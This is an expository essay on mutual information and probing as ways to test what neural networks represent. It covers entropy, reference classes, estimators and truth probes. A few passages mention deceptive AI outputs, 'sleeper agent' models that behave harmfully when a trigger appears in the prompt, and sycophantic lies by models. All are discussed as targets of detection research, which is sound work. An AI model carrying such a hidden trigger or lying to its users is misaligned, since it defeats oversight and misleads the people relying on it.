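# Mutual information and its computable approximations as tests of what a learned system represents

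## Features, internal states and the measure of shared information

Mutual information, a quantity from information theory, measures how much, on average, learning the value of one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Researchers who study neural networks rely on it, explicitly or implicitly, when they argue that a network "encodes" or "represents" some feature of the world because its internal states carry information about that feature. Computing it exactly is infeasible for most large networks, so researchers use substitutes: estimates from samples, the scores of trained classifiers, compressed file sizes and code lengths. A separate tradition, built on Kolmogorov complexity, replaces probabilities with the lengths of computer programs. All of these methods yield a number, but it is much less clear what one can conclude from a high or low value.

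### A computer in a shipping container

In *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge* (2021), the AI alignment researcher Alex Flint asks what it means, at the level of physics, to say that knowledge is accumulating in a region of a physically closed system, such as a shipping container with animals, plants and computers inside. Flint also asks how anyone could test that claim without knowing in advance what code the region uses, or where the supposed agent ends and its surroundings begin.

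If a robot vacuum cleaner had acquired a detailed model of human psychology, its owner would want to find out before the machine acted on it. Questioning the machine would be little use if its outputs might be deceptive, so Flint wanted a definition that applies directly to a system's internals.

One case in Flint's series of essays puts a computer with a camera in the container. The computer scans the interior, finds a certain object and stores the object's position in memory. This physical change shows up only across repetitions, because the memory cells do not resemble the object and are not labelled "position". If the container is set up many times with the object in different places, and the scan finishes each time, the final pattern in memory varies with the object's position. An observer who knew which patterns correspond to which positions could inspect the cells and tell where the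 object was. That correspondence is the physical fact in question, and it holds whatever number format the computer uses. Mutual information is the standard way to measure it.

Flint also gave a more abstract version, in which a list of numbers changes from step to step by a fixed rule and someone claims that knowledge is accumulating in some of the entries. A neural network nearly fits that description.

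### Features, internal states and probes

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called its activations, from the numbers before it. An *internal state* is any such set of numbers between input and output, such as the activations of one layer while the network processes the word "bank". In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) adopted this deliberately neutral term for states that may or may not qualify as representations.

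A *feature* is a property of the input or of the world that can take different values, such as a word's part of speech or an object's position. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that researchers use "feature" sometimes for a component inside the network and sometimes for a property of the input, which philosophers would call the vehicle of a representation and its content. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists several internal components that are called features, including single neurons, directions in activation space and nodes of a circuit. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space whose activation predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it. That definition is reasonable for their purposes,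 but it requires a structure to pass these tests before it counts as a feature. Keeping "feature" for the property outside the network and "internal state" for the numbers inside it lets us ask whether the two are related.

A *probe* is a predictor trained to read a feature from a model's internal states. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes a model *f* that maps an input *x* to an output, with internal state *f*ₗ(*x*) at layer *l*, and a probe *g* that maps *f*ₗ(*x*) to a guess about the feature *z*. If *f* judges the sentiment of a text, *g* might try to recover the part of speech of each word, which is not part of *f*'s task. Researchers run *f* on labelled examples, record its internal states, and train *g* to predict the labels from those states without changing *f*. The simplest common choice is a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activations and turns it into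 probabilities. The resulting score depends on the probe and the examples as well as on the model.

### Entropy and mutual information

Write Z for the feature and S for the internal state, and suppose for now that everyone agrees on how probable each combination of values is. Claude Shannon, in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, of 1948, worked out the theory for communication engineers, whose problem was to reproduce at one place a message from another. Its basic quantity is *entropy*, the average uncertainty about a variable:

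H(Z) = − Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

The sum runs over the possible values of Z, and the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. The location of an object equally likely to be in any of eight places has an entropy of 3 bits, the number of yes-or-no questions needed to find it. For a coin that lands heads with probability p, the formula becomes h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p). A coin with a 10% chance of heads has h(0.1) = 0.47 bits, less than a fair coin because an observer can usually guess the outcome.

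*Conditional entropy* is the uncertainty about the feature that remains after an observer has looked at the state, averaged over the states that occur:

H(Z|S) = Σ p(s) H(Z|S = s)

A particular reading can leave the observer less certain than before. The average cannot. *Mutual information* is the difference that looking makes:

I(Z;S) = H(Z) − H(Z|S) = Σ p(z,s) log₂ [ p(z,s) / (p(z) p(s)) ]

The expression on the right compares how often a feature value and a state occur together to how often they would if they were independent. It treats Z and S alike, so the state carries exactly as much information about the feature as the feature carries about the state. This symmetry suggests that representation requires something more than shared information, since a coastline does not represent the map that represents it.

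Mutual information is attractive partly because it is zero exactly when the variables are independent, so it detects any form of dependence. The ordinary correlation coefficient can miss dependence. Suppose an activation takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often, and a feature is present exactly when the activation is not 0. Their correlation is zero even though the activation determines the feature, while their mutual information equals the feature's full entropy, h(1/3) = 0.92 bits.

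The other property is that the measure does not depend on the code. The formula uses only the probabilities of the values, not their names or the voltages that realise them. If the computer in the container records one of eight positions in three memory cells, there are 40,320 ways of assigning the eight patterns to the eight places, and each gives 3 bits. More generally, applying any injective function (one that never sends two different inputs to the same output) to the state leaves the mutual information unchanged. Mutual information therefore provides the test needed to answer Flint's question, one that works without knowledge of the encoding.

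### Ninety per cent agreement

Suppose a feature has two equally likely values, such as singular and plural, and one internal bit matches it 90% of the time, whichever value it has. This is a binary symmetric channel, which MacKay's *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* illustrates with a noisy disk drive that gets each bit wrong with a fixed probability.

Each of the two matching combinations has probability 0.45 and each of the two mismatches 0.05. Before looking at the bit, an observer has 1 bit of uncertainty about the feature. After looking, the odds are nine to one that the feature matches the bit, whichever value the bit has, which leaves h(0.1) = 0.1 × 3.32 + 0.9 × 0.152 = 0.47 bits of uncertainty. The mutual information is therefore 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. The other formula gives the same result: 0.9 × log₂(0.45/0.25) + 0.1 × log₂(0.05/0.25) = 0.76 − 0.23 = 0.53.

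A bit that agrees with the feature 90% of the time carries 0.53 bits of information about it, only about half of what is available. The figure rises to 0.92 bits at 99% agreement and falls to 0.19 at 75% and zero at 50%. A bit that agrees only 10% of the time also carries 0.53 bits, because an observer can reverse it.

Agreement between a feature and an internal state means little without the base rate. If 90% of the nouns are singular and the internal bit always indicates "singular", the bit matches the noun's number 90% of the time but carries no information about it.

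Probes usually give probabilities rather than bare guesses, and *cross-entropy* is the usual way to score them. If a probe gave probability q(z|s) to the value that actually occurred, its penalty is −log₂ q(z|s), and the cross-entropy is the average penalty:

CE = − Σ p(z,s) log₂ q(z|s)

This average is never below H(Z|S), and it equals H(Z|S) only when the probe's probabilities are the true ones, so H(Z) − CE can never exceed I(Z;S). In the example, a probe that puts 90% on the value shown by the internal bit averages 0.47 bits and recovers the whole 0.53. A probe that puts 99% on that value makes the same guesses, but each error adds more to the average. Its average is 0.68 bits, and it recovers only 0.32. At 99.99% the average is 1.33 bits, which is worse than the 1 bit the observer would get by ignoring the state and giving each value 50%.

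Belinkov notes that training a probe can be seen as estimating the mutual information between a state and a feature. If the true probabilities are known, any error makes this estimate too low, because a poor probe misses some of the information in the state. A low score can therefore mean, as Barez and colleagues remark, either that the information is absent or that the probe is not expressive enough to extract it.

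### Three claims inside the word "encodes"

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), Azaria and Mitchell reported that a probe could decode from a language model's activations whether a statement was true or false. According to Williams and colleagues, the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann objected that carrying information does not make a state a belief; one must also show that the state drives behaviour appropriate to its content. The finding is much weaker than the title suggests, and the verb "encodes" tends to obscure the difference.

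In its weakest sense, "represents" means that the state carries information about the feature, so that I(Z;S) is greater than zero. This condition is easy to meet. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) gives the example of tree rings, which carry information about the age of a tree, and according to Flint even a rock in orbit picks up traces of human affairs.

A stronger claim is that the information is *readable*, which always depends on the kind of decoder reading it. Suppose one internal bit is a fair coin toss, and a second bit equals the first when the feature is absent and differs from it when the feature is present. Each bit alone carries no information about the feature, but the pair determines it, and so carries one full bit if the feature is present half the time. A linear probe trained on cross-entropy can then do no better than predict fifty-fifty every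 time, while a probe that can compare the two bits recovers the feature completely. The signals that leave the retina similarly contain the identity of the object in view, as Baker and colleagues mention, but a linear decoder cannot extract it without further processing.

The strongest claim is that the system *uses* the information. If an activation copied the feature perfectly but the next layer multiplied it by zero, the simplest probe would score 100%, yet the network's output would be the same if the activation were pure noise. Belinkov traces the difficulty to the procedure: researchers train the model and the probe in separate steps, and the original task is no longer involved when they score the probe. Testing whether the system uses the information requires an *intervention*, a deliberate change to the state to see whether later computation or output changes with it.

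Success at one of these does not guarantee success at the others. Later layers of a network are not linear, so they may use information that a linear probe misses. A state can also affect behaviour without carrying any information about the feature. For example, drivers may pass a petrol station because their fuel gauge is stuck on "full", whatever the level in the tank.

Careful authors also switch between these senses of "encodes". Barez and colleagues list "P is encoded" among the conclusions that a probe can properly support, and "the model uses P" among those it cannot. Here "encoded" means *carried*. They use a stricter sense in the same survey when they warn that a complex probe may show only that a property is computable from the state, and not that the state encodes it in any meaningful sense.

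### What a certificate would have to establish

For some purposes, it is enough to show that information is present and readable in a model's activations. Barez and colleagues describe work by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) on "sleeper agents", language models that behave normally until a trigger, such as a particular year in the prompt, sets off harmful behaviour. A simple linear detector on the activations separated triggered from untriggered inputs with a score above 99%, where chance is 50%. Such a detector can serve as an alarm even if we don't know whether the model itself relies on that direction in its activations.

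Saying that the model *represents* something claims more than that the two share information. Williams and colleagues describe a representation as an internal component whose function is to encode information about something external and so to drive appropriate behaviour. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) works with three conditions: the state bears information about the property, the system uses that information, and the state can misrepresent the property. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses similar criteria from Harding (2023) but drops the misrepresentation condition, arguing that representation and misrepresentation alone do not explain anything. Flint questions whether use is necessary, because a ship's chart seems to hold knowledge of the coast even if the ship sinks before anyone consults it, and because the owner of the vacuum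 cleaner would like a warning before the machine acts. Perhaps the condition should require only that the system could act on the information.

Even on the more lenient view, positive mutual information between a state and a feature is not enough to show that the state represents the feature. The system's own later computation must be able to extract the information, which it may do better or worse than the experimenter's probe. The system must also act on the information, or be able to. The state must stand for this feature rather than a correlated one, as a word's frequency is correlated with its part of speech. If representation requires that misrepresentation be possible, there must also be a fact about when the state is wrong, which mutual information does not capture. For example, inverting an internal bit that matches a binary feature 90% of the time leaves the mutual information unchanged,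 but if the bit is supposed to report the feature, the inverted version is wrong 90% of the time.

If a state shares no information with a feature, it offers nothing about that feature to read or use. But the mutual information must be zero for the whole state, and a failed probe does not establish that. Parts of a state that individually share no information with the feature can still share some jointly, as in the example of the pair of bits and the coin toss. The value also depends on the probabilities used to calculate it. If a fuel gauge sticks on "full" for a month, its needle shares zero bits with the level in the tank over that month, yet most drivers would say that it had been misrepresenting the level.

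## Why mutual information needs a probability distribution

Mutual information is a property of a probability distribution, so anyone who applies it to a pair of physical objects has to specify a distribution over their states. The fuel gauge that shared zero bits with the tank during its month on "full" might share much more information with it over a year of ordinary driving. Neither figure describes the gauge on one particular afternoon.

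### One look inside the container

Every term in the formula for I(Z;S) is a probability. *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017), an influential study of how much information a network's layers retain about their inputs, therefore starts its definition with two random variables and their joint distribution.

Suppose an observer opens Flint's shipping container once and finds the object in the fifth of its eight places and the pattern 101 in the computer's memory. This gives one pair of values and no probabilities. The only distribution based on the snapshot alone assigns that pair probability 1. Then p(z,s), p(z) and p(s) all equal 1, and the formula gives log₂ 1 = 0. It would give 0 for any two things in any snapshot, even an accurate chart and the coast it depicts. The memory may well track the object, but whether it does depends on what the memory would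 have held if the object had been elsewhere, and a single observation cannot show that.

An observer can get a distribution from a snapshot by treating its parts as repeated draws, for instance by pairing each point on the chart with a point on the coast. But the observer has to choose the pairing and decide that the points are comparable.

Perhaps the trouble is only that mutual information is an average. *Pointwise mutual information* removes the average and scores a single pair of values:

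i(z;s) = log₂ [ p(z,s) / (p(z) p(s)) ] = log₂ [ p(z|s) / p(z) ]

The score is positive if the state makes that feature value more probable and negative if the state makes it less probable. Averaging the score over all pairs gives I(Z;S). In *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker*, the philosopher Andrea Scarantino calls the score for a single pair singular mutual information. He recommends it for cases like a monkey's alarm call, where we want to know what information a particular call gives its hearers rather than what calls give them on average.

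Fred Dretske, whose book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) brought Shannon's theory into the philosophy of mind, also wanted such a measure. His version took the surprise value of a state of affairs, −log₂ p(z), and subtracted the uncertainty that remained after the signal. As Scarantino points out, the second quantity is still an average, and it is the same for every state of affairs. If a source has four equally likely states and a signal changes their probabilities to 0.07, 0.80, 0.07 and 0.06, Dretske's measure gives 0.96 bits for all four, even though the signal makes one state more likely and the other three less likely. Pointwise mutual information gives 1.68 bits for the state that rose to 0.80, −1.84 for each of the two that fell to 0.07, and −2.06 for the one that fell to 0.06.

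That is an improvement, but it still requires a distribution. The denominator contains p(z), the probability of that value before anyone looks at the state, which can't be determined from the pair alone. If the object was equally likely to be in any of the eight places and the memory is always right, finding 101 together with the fifth place scores 3 bits, but the same pair scores 0 if the object was bolted to the fifth place. The score also doesn't measure how probable the feature becomes. A signal scores 1 bit whether it raises the feature's probability from 1% to 2% or from 50% to 100%.

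### Three places to get the probabilities

Researchers who train probes usually estimate probabilities from a data set by counting how often each feature value occurs with each state. Anyone can check the counts, but they describe only the examples that somebody happened to collect. Counting also fails for events that happen once. The philosopher Ruth Millikan, whose objections Scarantino discusses, gives the example of a girl's mitten lying on the path to the side door. Her family can learn from it that she is home from school, even if no mitten has ever lain there before.

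A second method is to run the same physical system many times, as Flint proposed for the container. The experimenter creates the distribution by choosing what to vary, so this works for a single system. A problem Flint noticed is that light from the object not only reaches the camera but also strikes the computer's case and alters it microscopically, so the exact physical state of the case may share as much information with the object's position as the memory does.

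One reader replied that this depends on what else varies, and explained why using the one-time pad, a cipher that combines each message bit A with a key bit B to produce a ciphertext bit C. C is 0 if A and B match and 1 if they differ. Suppose A is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

- If the key bit is a fair coin toss, C is 1 half the time whatever the message, and I(A;C) = 0.
- Someone who knows that the key bit is 0 nine times in ten has a noisy copy of the message that agrees with it 90% of the time, and gets 0.53 bits.
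- Someone who holds the key recovers the message exactly, so that I(A;C|B), the mutual information once B is known, is 1 bit.

The ciphertext is the same in all three cases. Likewise, light from everything else in the container falls on the computer's case. If the experimenter keeps the other objects still from run to run, the marks on the case track the one object that moves. If everything moves unpredictably, marks from the other objects can obscure that object's marks. Flint's example is therefore less damaging to mutual information than it looks, but how much information the case carries is undefined until someone specifies the background.

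The remaining option is to use an observer's degrees of belief, which exist even for events that never repeat. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, show how far these beliefs can be from the truth. In the two-valued version of their example, X and Y are independent fair coins, but an observer believes that they match two times in three. Under the true distribution, the mutual information is 0. Calculated from the observer's beliefs alone, it is 1 − h(1/3) = 0.08 bits, so the observer expects to learn something about X by looking at Y. Pimentel and Cotterell prefer to score the beliefs against what actually happens. The average penalty for predicting X is then 1 bit before looking at Y and ½ log₂(3/2) + ½ log₂ 3 = 1.08 bits after, so the "information" is −0.08 bits and the observer would predict better without looking.

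Pimentel and Cotterell quote the psychologists Gallistel and King, who found the subjectivity of the purely belief-based measure "deeply unsettling". Scarantino addresses this by using the degree of belief that is rational given stated evidence. Given what the family knows, the mitten raises the rational degree of belief that the girl is home, whether or not mittens have a track record as a sign of this. This makes the value objective once the evidence is fixed, but two observers with different evidence can still correctly get different values from the same signal. The universal distribution, built from the lengths of computer programs, is a more ambitious attempt to settle the starting beliefs.

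### One network, several sets of photographs

The same dependence affects ordinary claims about neural networks. Suppose an image classifier with frozen weights has an internal bit that is 1 whenever the picture contains grass, and the feature of interest is whether the picture contains a cow. Half the photographs in each collection below contain a cow.

In the first collection, from farms, 95% of the cow pictures contain grass and 5% of the others do. The bit agrees with the feature 95% of the time, and the mutual information is 1 − h(0.05) = 0.71 bits. In a second, mixed collection, grass is equally common with and without a cow, so the bit and the feature are independent and their mutual information is zero. In a third, the cows are mostly on beaches and the other pictures mostly show lawns.

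| Photographs | Bit agrees with "cow" | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Farms | 95% | 0.71 bits |
| Mixed | 50% | 0 bits |
| Beaches | 5% | 0.71 bits |
| Farms and mixed, in equal parts | 72.5% | 0.15 bits |
| Farms and beaches, in equal parts | 50% | 0 bits |

The model's weights are the same in every row. Farms and beaches each give 0.71 bits of mutual information, but pooling them gives zero bits, so the pooled value is not the average of the separate values.

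Pointwise mutual information varies in the same way. A photograph of a cow on grass produces the same activations in every collection, but the value is log₂(0.475/0.25) = 0.93 bits among the farm pictures, 0 in the mixed collection and −3.32 bits among the beach pictures, where grass is a sign that there is no cow.

The claim that "the bit carries 0.71 bits about cows" is therefore about the network and the farm photographs together. The farm photographs are the right collection for testing whether the bit would work as a cow alarm in the pasture. The mixed collection is much better for testing whether the network distinguishes cows from their surroundings, because its surroundings don't indicate whether a cow is present.

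### Facts that never vary, and networks trained once

Mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of either variable. If a feature has only one value, its entropy is zero, so its mutual information with any other variable is also zero.

This is a problem when a network learns a law of nature. Suppose engineers train a network to predict where thrown balls land, and find a weight that has settled at 9.8, the acceleration due to gravity in metres per second squared, which later layers use as a physicist would. Most people would say the network had learned the strength of gravity. But gravity was the same for every throw, so the mutual information I(Z;S) is 0.

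The engineers could get positive mutual information in two ways. They could build a simulator with eight strengths of gravity and train a network at each strength. If the weight always matches the strength of gravity, the two share 3 bits across the eight networks. Or they could base the calculation on a person's uncertainty. Someone who thinks eight values are equally likely gains 3 bits by reading the weight, while someone who already knows the value gains none. Both methods are sensible, but they replace the original question with one about a population of networks or a person's beliefs. Only the second method works for a mathematical truth, such as that 17 is prime, because no simulator can make it false.

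A similar difficulty hides in the common remark that a language model's knowledge is "in the weights". Once training ends, the weights are one long list of numbers, and one list has no distribution. *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?* (2019) makes the missing ingredient explicit. Write D for the training data, w for the weights, and q(w|D) for the distribution of weights that training on D would produce. The overall distribution q(w) is the average of q(w|D) over all possible training data sets. The information that the weights contain about the data is then

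I(w;D) = average over D of KL( q(w|D) ‖ q(w) )

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two distributions, with the average taken under the first.

If there are 1,024 equally likely data sets and training always turns each into a different list of weights, the mutual information between data set and weights is 10 bits. If training is still deterministic but produces only four different lists, equally often, it is 2 bits. If only one data set is possible, it is 0 bits, however much that data set contains. A single trained network could have come from any of these three cases.

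Researchers cannot train a network on every possible data set, so they make assumptions instead. *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (2017) assumes a log-uniform prior on each weight, which treats every order of magnitude as equally likely, and it defines the spread of weights after training instead of measuring it. These assumptions give an upper bound that is easy to compute. The prior has a reasonable defence, since it is the only one that does not depend on the scale of the weights, and it closely matches the weights of real trained networks. But the prior does not sum to one, so the bound is defined only up to an arbitrary added constant. The bound may be useful for comparing networks under the same assumptions, but it does not measure how many bits a single network contains.

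Information about the training data is different from information about the world. If Paris is the capital of France in every possible training set, that fact has zero entropy, so its mutual information with the weights is zero even if the model answers correctly every time. The value can be positive only if the distribution includes training sets in which France has a different capital.

### Dretske's doorbell and Millikan's bacteria

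Philosophers met this problem long before anyone probed a language model. Dretske, who wanted to explain knowledge in terms of information, held that a signal carries the information that p if the probability of p is 1 given the signal and what the receiver already knows, but less than 1 given the receiver's knowledge alone. Under the second condition, nothing can carry the information that 17 is prime to someone who is already certain of it, so Dretske's definition has its own constant-fact problem. The first condition means that information is never false, so error has to be explained in some other way.

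Hardly any real signal meets the standard. A ringing doorbell doesn't guarantee a visitor, since a wire might have shorted. Dretske responded by treating some background facts as *channel conditions*, which we may take as settled, such as sound wiring and the absence of a button-pressing demon. Scarantino replies that children who ring and run away are too common for their absence to be taken as settled. Choosing channel conditions means choosing a distribution, because each condition gets probability 1, so the information the doorbell carries depends on which conditions we choose.

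In *Probability and information*, the philosopher Patrick Suppes thought the requirement of probability 1 was a mistake, but not one that defeats Dretske's general plan. Millikan argued in *What has Natural Information to do with Intentional Representation?* (2001) that most of what an animal needs to know about its surroundings is not available as information of this strict kind. Dretske also offered a version based on laws of nature, and later required only a correlation that persists for some reason. But if imperfect correlations count, someone has to specify where to measure them.

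That is the *reference-class problem*: an individual case belongs to many classes, with different frequencies in each. Millikan illustrates it with marine bacteria that carry tiny magnets. In the northern hemisphere the bacteria swim towards magnetic north, which takes them down to water with less oxygen, where they thrive. In the southern hemisphere magnetic north leads up instead. Suppose the magnet in one bacterium points north. The probability that there is less oxygen in that direction is high if we count only northern waters, and lower if we count all the oceans. Millikan adds that nothing in the definition rules out counting only a star-shaped patch of sea drawn around that one bacterium. The farm and beach photographs are like the two hemispheres.

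*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) starts from the fact that finite data give only averages over groups, not the probability for an individual, such as the chance that a particular life insurance policyholder dies within a year. Different groupings can give very different estimates, and collecting more data does not in general single out one grouping as correct.

Ulrich Stegmann writes in *Prospects for probabilistic theories of natural information* that Millikan eventually abandoned the correlational theory, partly because of reference classes. She proposed that the relevant class is the set of cases the animal or its species has actually encountered in using the signal. Scarantino finds this promising, but observes that it makes information relative to a user, much as a tree is climbable for a squirrel and not for a cow. For a neural network, the nearest equivalent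 is probably the training data, which is at least a principled choice. I(Z;S) would then measure how well a state tracks a feature over the inputs that shaped it. A probe's score seldom measures this, because researchers usually compute it on labelled examples they assembled themselves.

### Doing without probabilities

In 2006 the philosophers Jonathan Cohen and Aaron Meskin proposed defining information without probabilities. On their theory, a signal carries information about a state of affairs if the signal would not have occurred had the state of affairs been absent. They exclude cases where this is true only because the state of affairs could not have been absent. This definition requires no choice of reference class and does not refer to what the receiver knows.

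The theory handles some of the earlier cases well. If the object in the container is bolted to the fifth place, its position never varies, but the memory still carries information about it because the memory would have held a different pattern had the object been elsewhere. On this theory, the grass detector carries no information about the cow in any of the collections, because erasing the cow from a pasture would leave the bit at 1. Like Shannon's and Dretske's theories, this one cannot account for information about necessary facts.

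It is hard to decide what would have happened if there had been no cow in the picture. The photographer might have photographed the same pasture without it, or gone to the beach. At the beach, the bit would have been 0, so it does carry information about the cow after all. Cohen and Meskin accept that context affects how we judge statements about what would have happened, but hold that their truth does not depend on anyone's knowledge. Even so, the theory needs a rule for picking the relevant alternative, and that rule replaces much of what the distribution provided.

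Scarantino objected, in *Shell games, information, and counterfactuals* (2008), that the theory excludes genuine cases of information transmission. In the shell game, which comes from Dretske, a peanut is under one of four shells, and two people see that the third shell is empty. One already knows that the first two are empty and so learns that the peanut is under the fourth, a gain of 1 bit. For the other, the probability that the peanut is under the fourth shell rises only from 1/4 to 1/3, a pointwise gain of 0.42 bits. A theory that leaves out what people already know gives the same result for both.

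Demir's *Counterfactuals vs. conditional probabilities* (2008) examined the advantages that Cohen and Meskin had claimed for their counterfactual theory, including a simpler ontology and greater objectivity, and concluded that none of them was really an advantage. The theory also gives only a yes or a no, which limits its use for studying neural networks. It cannot rank a bit that agrees with a feature 90% of the time below one that agrees 99% of the time. Alongside a probability measure, it is still useful to ask what would change if the feature changed, and experimenters can answer this by building the altered inputs.

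### Truth probes on unfamiliar data

In Stegmann's example, footprints on a forest floor may greatly raise the probability that quail are present, but they would raise it much less if the forest also held many pheasants with similar feet. Similarly, a probe's score on held-out examples from its own data set measures how strong a correlation is in that data set, but not how widely the correlation holds.

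Levinstein and Herrmann tested Azaria and Mitchell's truth probe and found that probes trained on affirmative statements failed on the same statements when a "not" was added.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) shows where in the network this happens. It reports AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes trained on simple affirmative statements were near-perfect on those statements from layer 4 onwards. In layers 4 to 10, the same probes scored about 0 on negated statements, meaning they almost always ranked the false statement above the true one. A direction in the activations that tracked whether a city and a country belong together would produce this pattern, because it would give similar scores to "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France". In the middle layers, the probes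 generalised well to negated statements.

The early failure is therefore like the one with the beach photographs. The states still separate true negated statements from false ones, but a predictor fitted to affirmative statements labels the true ones false and the false ones true. If affirmative and negated statements are equally common and nothing indicates which kind a given statement is, the direction the predictor uses doesn't help predict whether the statement is true.

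*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that more capable models represent truth more consistently across statements and their negations, and that probes trained on plain statements generalise well to question answering. Levinstein and Herrmann's result may therefore not hold for newer models.

But probes still fail under other changes of data. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B, a large open model from Meta, scored above 0.95 on data like their training data, and probes trained on any of five kinds of truth transferred well to the others. A probe trained on "expectation-inverted" lies scored about 0.28 on those five kinds, well below guessing. Probes trained on sycophantic lies, in which a model says what its user wants to hear, also failed to transfer. For sycophancy, transfer was substantially better in models not yet trained as chat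 assistants, so later training can also change which correlations hold.

Some shifts matter much more than others. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) tested truth probes on medical questions. The probes mostly still worked when the register (the style of the wording) changed, but they failed under negation and on a different collection of questions, even when both collections came from exams. Changing the medical specialty did less damage than changing the collection, which would have been hard to guess, since two sets of medical exams look more alike than two branches of medicine. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), from Google, found that probes performed poorly when inputs became very long or turned into conversations with several turns, which are both routine in deployed systems.

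In any of these failures, the mutual information may have fallen, as in the mixed photographs, or it may be intact and the old probe may not decode it correctly. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a clear example of the second case. Its probes were fitted on examples in which the model complied with instructions about what to answer. In such examples the true answer and the prescribed answer can determine each other exactly, so even a perfect score does not show which of the two the probe has learned to detect. When the two answers differed, the probe could fail even though truth was still linearly recoverable from the activations. More examples of the same kind would not have helped, because the fitting data needed to include cases in which the two answers varied independently.

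## Estimating mutual information from samples

Even after researchers specify a distribution, they don't know its probabilities. They have to estimate the mutual information from a sample, perhaps a few thousand words, each with a label and a list of activations. Some methods tend to overestimate it, even when it is zero, and others underestimate it, so an estimate means little unless we know which method produced it.

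### Counting in bins

The most direct method is to estimate the probabilities by counting. A researcher cuts the range of each activation into intervals, which divides the space of possible states into bins. They count how often each feature value occurs in each bin, divide by the number of examples, and put the fractions into the formula for I(Z;S) as if they were the true probabilities.

If the fractions were the true probabilities, binning could only lose information, because it merges states that may differ in what they indicate about the feature. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2020) describes the true mutual information between continuous variables as the upper limit of the values from all possible binnings.

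A finite sample adds an error in the other direction. Suppose the feature is a fair coin toss unrelated to the network, and a researcher splits each of ten activations at its median into "high" and "low", which makes 1,024 cells. If the cells are equally likely and there are 1,000 examples, many examples are alone in their cell, and a cell with one example seems to determine the feature perfectly. The estimate averages about 0.63 bits, although the true value is zero. With twenty activations there are about a million cells, nearly every example is alone, and the estimate is almost exactly 1 bit. A million examples would reduce the error for ten activations to less than 0.001 bits, but one layer of a language model can have thousands of activations.

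*Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman, 2025) generalizes this argument. If every component of the two variables ranges over a width A, and the finest detail in their joint distribution has size a, an accurate estimate needs far more than (A/a)^K examples, where K is the total number of components in both variables. If A/a = 10 and K = 10, that is far more than ten billion examples. The estimate also depends on the bin width, which became an issue in the dispute over whether networks compress their inputs as they learn.

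### Counting neighbours

In 2004 Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger published a method, now known as KSG, in which the size of the cells adapts to the data. It applies to two continuous variables, such as an object's position and a layer's activations. For each example, the method finds the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour, where the distance between two examples is the larger of their distance in the feature and their distance in the state. It then counts how many other examples lie within that distance in the feature alone (n_z) and in the state alone (n_s). With N examples, the estimate is

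I(Z;S) ≈ ψ(k) + ψ(N) − average of [ ψ(n_z + 1) + ψ(n_s + 1) ]

The result is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). The symbol ψ denotes the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers.

Suppose there are 10,000 examples and k is 3, and that around one example 100 others are close in the feature and 100 are close in the state. If the feature and state were independent, we would expect about 100 × 100 / 10,000 = 1 example to be close in both. There are three, so this example counts as evidence of dependence. It contributes 1.32 bits to the average, less than log₂ 3 = 1.58 because the digamma function corrects for the small count. In effect, KSG estimates the pointwise mutual information at each example and averages the results.

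The KSG estimator assumes that the probability density is roughly constant within each neighbourhood. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, even the nearest neighbour is usually far away, so the assumption fails. Gao and colleagues showed in 2015 that KSG can also need exponentially many examples when the variables are strongly dependent.

### The probe bound

A trained probe avoids estimating how states are distributed because it only has to predict the feature from the state. As noted earlier, H(Z) minus the probe's cross-entropy can never exceed I(Z;S).

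To see why, split the cross-entropy into two parts, with q(z|s) again standing for the probe's probabilities:

CE = − Σ p(z,s) log₂ q(z|s)

= − Σ p(z,s) log₂ p(z|s) + Σ p(z,s) log₂ [ p(z|s) / q(z|s) ]

= H(Z|S) + average over s of KL( p(z|s) ‖ q(z|s) )

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the probe's, and it is never negative. The reason is that ln x ≤ x − 1 for every positive x. Therefore Σ p ln(q/p) ≤ Σ p (q/p − 1) = Σ q − Σ p, which is at most 0 because p sums to 1 and q to no more than 1. The divergence is minus the left-hand side, apart from the change of units. Substituting into I(Z;S) = H(Z) − H(Z|S) gives

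I(Z;S) = H(Z) − CE + average KL ≥ H(Z) − CE

*On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair et al., 2019) credits this bound to Barber and Agakov (2003). The equation also gives the gap between the bound and the true mutual information. In the earlier example of a bit that matches the feature 90% of the time, the overconfident probe recovered 0.32 of the 0.53 bits. The missing 0.21 bits are the divergence between the probe's predicted 99% and the true 90%.

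The bound holds for any probe, linear or deep, and a lower cross-entropy makes it tighter, so Pimentel and colleagues advise using the best probe available. Computing the bound requires the feature's entropy, H(Z). Poole and colleagues note that researchers can still compare two states when H(Z) is unknown, since it is the same for both. But the divergences may differ. If a probe's cross-entropy is 0.1 bits lower on layer 12 than on layer 5, layer 12 may carry more information about the feature, or the same information in a form that suits the probe.

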